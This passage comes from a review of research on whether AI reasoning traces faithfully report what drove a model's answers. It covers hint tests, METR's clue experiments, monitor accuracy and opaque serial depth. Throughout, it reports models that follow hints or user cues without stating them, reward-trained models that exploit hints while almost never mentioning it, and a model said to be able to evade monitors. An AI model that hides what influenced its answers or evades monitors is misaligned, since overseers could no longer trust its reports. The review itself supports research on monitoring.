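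Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, adding six kinds of hint to exam-style questions from the MMLU and GPQA datasets. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hints that changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the omissions were not due to lack of space. Training that rewarded models for their answers raised the rates of mentioning hints modestly before they levelled off. When such training taught models to exploit hints for reward, their traces mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

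### Newer measurements

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight (downloadable) models, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, excluding one kind of hint that only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list and rarely worked. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each of two judging methods found an acknowledgement of the hint.

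| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Keywords, then a panel of models |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Tags around the question contain an answer key | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone gained unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4 | 88.4 |
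| All five | 69.7 | 82.6 |

The professor hint ranks second to last by one method and first by the other. The keyword method counts any phrase such as "the professor believes", whereas Claude Sonnet 4 was asked whether the trace depended on the hint to reach its answer. Faithfulness rates therefore depend on the judge as well as the model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, almost twice its score in the 2025 study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

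Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear relation to model size. Keywords referring to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. Young takes this to mean that models suppress acknowledgement of the hint, but final answers leave out most of the reasoning anyway.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies…*, tested 15 open-weight models on subtler influences. One question concerned a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The prompt also revealed the user's leanings, either in a summary or through raw material such as emails, and either in the user's message or in the output of a tool. A trace passed only if it stated a decision to tailor the answer, since a trace can mention a preference without admitting to following it. They then calculated

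unstated following = share of answers that match the cue × (1 − share of those whose trace states the decision)

All 15 models stated the decision less often when the cue came from a tool, and also when they had to infer the preference. The rate at which they followed a cue without saying so was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for cues from a tool than for cues in the user's message.

Coincidence may account for part of this gap. Each question has two opposing sides, and the cues favour each side equally often, so a model that ignored the cue but always took a side would match it half the time. Answers matched 58% of the time when the user's message stated the preference and 43% when the model had to infer it from a tool's output. The cue probably had no influence on some of the matching answers, and their traces correctly left it out. If tool cues have less influence than user cues, a larger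 share of their matches are coincidences, which would widen the gap even if models reported every cue they used. Gema and colleagues kept only cases in which the model took no firm side without the cue, but an undecided model can still pick the cued side by chance.

### What the test can miss

The test keeps only answers that changed, so it misses cases where the model used a cue but would have given the same answer without it. For example, if the professor names the answer the model would have chosen anyway, the answer stays the same whether the model worked it out or trusted the professor.

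The test can also count influence where there was none, because a model that is almost equally likely to choose either of two options may switch by chance. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, addressed this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It replaced the multiple-choice questions with maths problems whose answers are whole numbers, and kept only problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts. If the model then solves one after receiving a clue, it almost certainly used the clue.

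Noticing a hint, using it and reporting it are also separate. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), models mentioned hints unprompted in 20.7% of trials, but 99.4% of the time they confirmed seeing the hint when asked afterwards. A model may see a hint and ignore it, so this gap does not show how many answers were influenced by an unreported hint. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports that steering Gemma 3 12B raised its acknowledgement of hints from 47% to 54%, while its use of them barely changed, from 71% to 70%.

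### Whether silence means unfaithfulness

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a trace that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a short text cannot list everything that affected an answer. It offers two kinds of evidence for this.

Sampling more traces for each question makes it more likely that at least one mentions the hint. With the professor hint, this probability was close to 90% for 16 hint-following traces from a small Gemma model. The paper interprets the rise as a sign that the traces are incomplete. But the same rise would appear if the model mentioned the hint only occasionally. If each trace independently had a 13% chance of mentioning it, the chance for 16 traces would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%, and someone reading a single trace would still usually find no mention.

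The other kind of evidence is stronger. Let x be the question and c its trace, let xₕ and cₕ be the versions with the hint, and let p be the probability of the hinted answer. The paper separates two effects, averaged over many questions:

direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

The direct effect is the effect on the answer of adding the hint to the question while keeping the original trace. The indirect effect is the effect of keeping the original question but replacing the trace with the one the model wrote when given the hint. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the traces did not mention the hint. The hint therefore changed the reasoning in the trace, which changed the answer.

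A trace can thus affect the answer without showing why the model wrote it. Suppose the running example with the query F included a remark that a logic professor expects a yes. A model might write "C gives E; E gives F" and answer yes because of those lines, without mentioning that the remark led it to invent a rule. The forward-chaining checker would reject the invented rule even without access to the remark. In a chemistry question, the model might instead slightly overstate a fact, which a reader could easily miss.

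METR proposes a looser standard, under which a trace passes if it either mentions the clue or shows every major step of working it out. Suppose the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7. The trace gives a false source for the calculation but shows all of it, so it passes METR's standard even though it fails the usual test.

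METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty and measured how well each model could solve them without written steps. When a clue needed written steps, 3 of 21,272 traces plausibly failed the looser standard. OpenAI's o3, used as a detector without seeing the clues, identified 99.3% of the traces that relied on a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. It did almost as well on clues that needed no written steps.

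These results come from favourable conditions. METR used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and kept only the clues that the models used reliably. A trace that reaches the answer to a very hard problem without solving it also looks suspicious. When Gema and colleagues asked a monitor, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, to detect tailored opinions, where either answer could be sincere, its AUC was only 0.71 to 0.73. Also showing it the trace raised the AUC by at most 0.02.

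### When a task needs written steps

METR's results fit a more general argument that some tasks require written intermediate steps. If a task, such as a large Horn problem, needs a longer chain of dependent operations than the model's layers can perform in one pass, the model must write some intermediate results in the text, because only written tokens return to the bottom layer.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn this into a measurement. They treat a model as a circuit of simple operations, each with at most two inputs. Operations that can run at the same time add no depth, so adding four numbers has depth 2: add two pairs, then add the results. The depth of a function f is

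depth(f) = min over circuits C for f of [max over paths P in C of length(P)]

The serial depth of a function f is the length of the longest path in the shallowest circuit that computes f, excluding impractically large circuits. The opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between points in the computation that are marked as readable, such as the written tokens.

Finding the shallowest circuit is generally intractable, but the depth of any working circuit is an upper bound on the minimum depth. For Gemma 3 27B, Brown-Cohen and colleagues obtained a bound of 11,322 + 20 log₂ T for a text of T tokens. At the model's maximum of 131,072 tokens, the bound is 11,662, of which only 340 comes from the length of the text.

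Other designs allow much more hidden computation. The table shows how depth grows, ignoring constant factors, for a model with L layers of width D.

| Design | What it passes on between written tokens | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Nothing except the text | L(log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | An internal state, updated at each token | (L + T) log D |
| Latent chain of thought with S unwritten steps | Internal vectors in place of words | S × L(log T + log D) |
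| Permanent memory made of internal vectors | Results of earlier hidden computation | No fixed limit |

DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts a whole passage and revises it repeatedly. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its opaque serial depth at 1.1 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if the intermediate text counts as readable, and 28.6 times if it doesn't.

In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose counting text as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, and if later changes have not added new kinds of output or given the tokens a different role. This rule lets developers estimate a model's opaque serial depth before training. By this measure, no open-weight model that reasons in text exceeds a depth of 17,000.

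### Why necessary text may still be unreadable or wrong

Sheffield and colleagues deliberately count text as readable even if later training has garbled it. They measure how much a model could compute between pieces of text, and leave open whether a person could follow the text. A theorem in *Ceiling of a Task* likewise allows a model to write its intermediate results in a private code. Training a model to imitate human writing encourages readable steps, but rewarding it for right answers does not require them. An early version of DeepSeek-R1 mixed English and Chinese in its traces. Kambhampati and colleagues note that training the model on curated English traces made its answers less accurate.

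Readable text may also show too little of how the model reached its answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a readable point in the computation shows the model's state at that point but doesn't explain its method. In the running example, a model might write only "C, D", which would be enough for the next step but would not show which rules it had used.

A model can also depend on an invalid step. The arithmetic experiments showed that a model can use the wrong quantity, continue from the result and still reach the right answer.

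Finally, the argument applies only to tasks that exceed the model's internal capacity, and an upper bound on depth is not enough to determine which tasks those are. Vompa and Tammet's deeper models solved shallow Horn problems without writing any intermediate steps, and a large model may be able to do the same.

The balance may also be shifting in current models. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* (2026) quotes OpenAI's report of "a substantial decrease" in how well the model's traces support monitoring. OpenAI has seen no evidence that GPT-6 Astra conceals reasoning within ordinary text, but warns that the model could evade monitors when instructed to. The cause of the decrease is unclear, but Sheffield and colleagues consider greater depth a plausible contributor. OpenAI's chief scientist has said the depth of its current models is within a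 factor of two of GPT-4's.

### Should anyone read traces as reasoning?

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that people should stop treating reasoning traces as thoughts. They say a reader who sees "aha" in a trace imagines a sudden insight, but the word only adds one more token to the context for the next prediction. They also reject trace length as a sign of effort. DeepSeek-R1's training spreads the reward for an answer evenly over the tokens before it, which they argue favours longer traces whether or not the reasoning improves.

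Kambhampati and colleagues are more concerned about users than about researchers who study how traces help a model. They cite an experiment in which participants who could not check the answers themselves were more likely to accept wrong ones after seeing a trace or a summary of it. In another study, DeepSeek-R1's traces were the most useful for training a smaller model, but participants rated them the hardest to interpret. Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that trust should come from checking the solution. They suggest thinking of a trace as text that a model adds to its own prompt because it makes a right answer more likely, and that need not mean anything to a human reader.

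Some of their other evidence is weaker than they suggest. They rely on the maze models that did well after training on swapped traces, but this result did not hold for a pretrained model. They also say that incorrect traces beat correct ones in their question-answering experiments, but the results were mixed.

METR, by contrast, treats the trace as a scratchpad and asks whether its contents help to detect a behaviour, even if the trace is incomplete. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike and colleagues argue that a single pass through the layers cannot carry out a search whose length depends on the problem. Because an answer alone cannot show where the reasoning went wrong, they want researchers to test the written steps rather than assume they are sound.

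The two positions are partly compatible, because a trace can be good evidence that the model used a leaked answer key even when it is poor evidence that the answer is right. Li and colleagues make a similar distinction between faithfulness and monitorability, which is whether an observer can detect a given behaviour. In one of their experiments, a monitor correctly identified which answers a hint had changed, but so did a rule that used only the final answers. The monitor's success therefore does not show whether the traces were faithful.

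The real disagreement is over how to build future models. If traces don't need to make sense to people, developers could optimise them only for accuracy and even replace the words with internal vectors, a possibility that Kambhampati and colleagues welcome. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would regard that as a loss, because opaque serial depth would grow with every unwritten step. METR's evidence favours keeping the words, at least for detecting behaviour that a model needs several steps to work out, but it gives users no reason to accept an answer because its trace sounds sensible.

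### What small models can settle

The small arithmetic models often gave right answers after invalid traces. This disproves the general claim that a right answer guarantees valid steps, so inferring valid steps from a right answer requires further evidence in any model. In the maze models, rewarding right answers improved accuracy without improving the steps. Large reasoning models are trained with the same kind of reward, so their accuracy is not evidence that their traces are valid.

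The percentages do not apply to large models. Even within the arithmetic study, the share of right answers with invalid traces rose steeply as the problems became longer. The swapped-trace result is also a poor guide to large models, since the maze models that did best with irrelevant traces had never learned a human language. A large model has already learned one, so it is more likely to use words in their ordinary sense.

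Evidence that a small model depends on its written chain is just as hard to apply to large models. The two-layer model seemed to read its answer off the chain, but a large model has many more layers, can recognise familiar problems and may repair an altered step. It could therefore write the same chain without needing it to reach the answer.

The number of rules in a randomly generated Horn problem acts much like a hint, because it can influence a model's answer without being part of the proof. But a forward-chaining trace has no place to mention the number, so its absence is not evidence of whether the model used it. A large reasoning model writing freely could mention such an influence. Researchers could combine the two approaches by giving such a model Horn problems that include a planted hint and are too deep to solve internally. They could then use a checker to find every invalid step,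 and read the free text to see whether the model acknowledged the hint.
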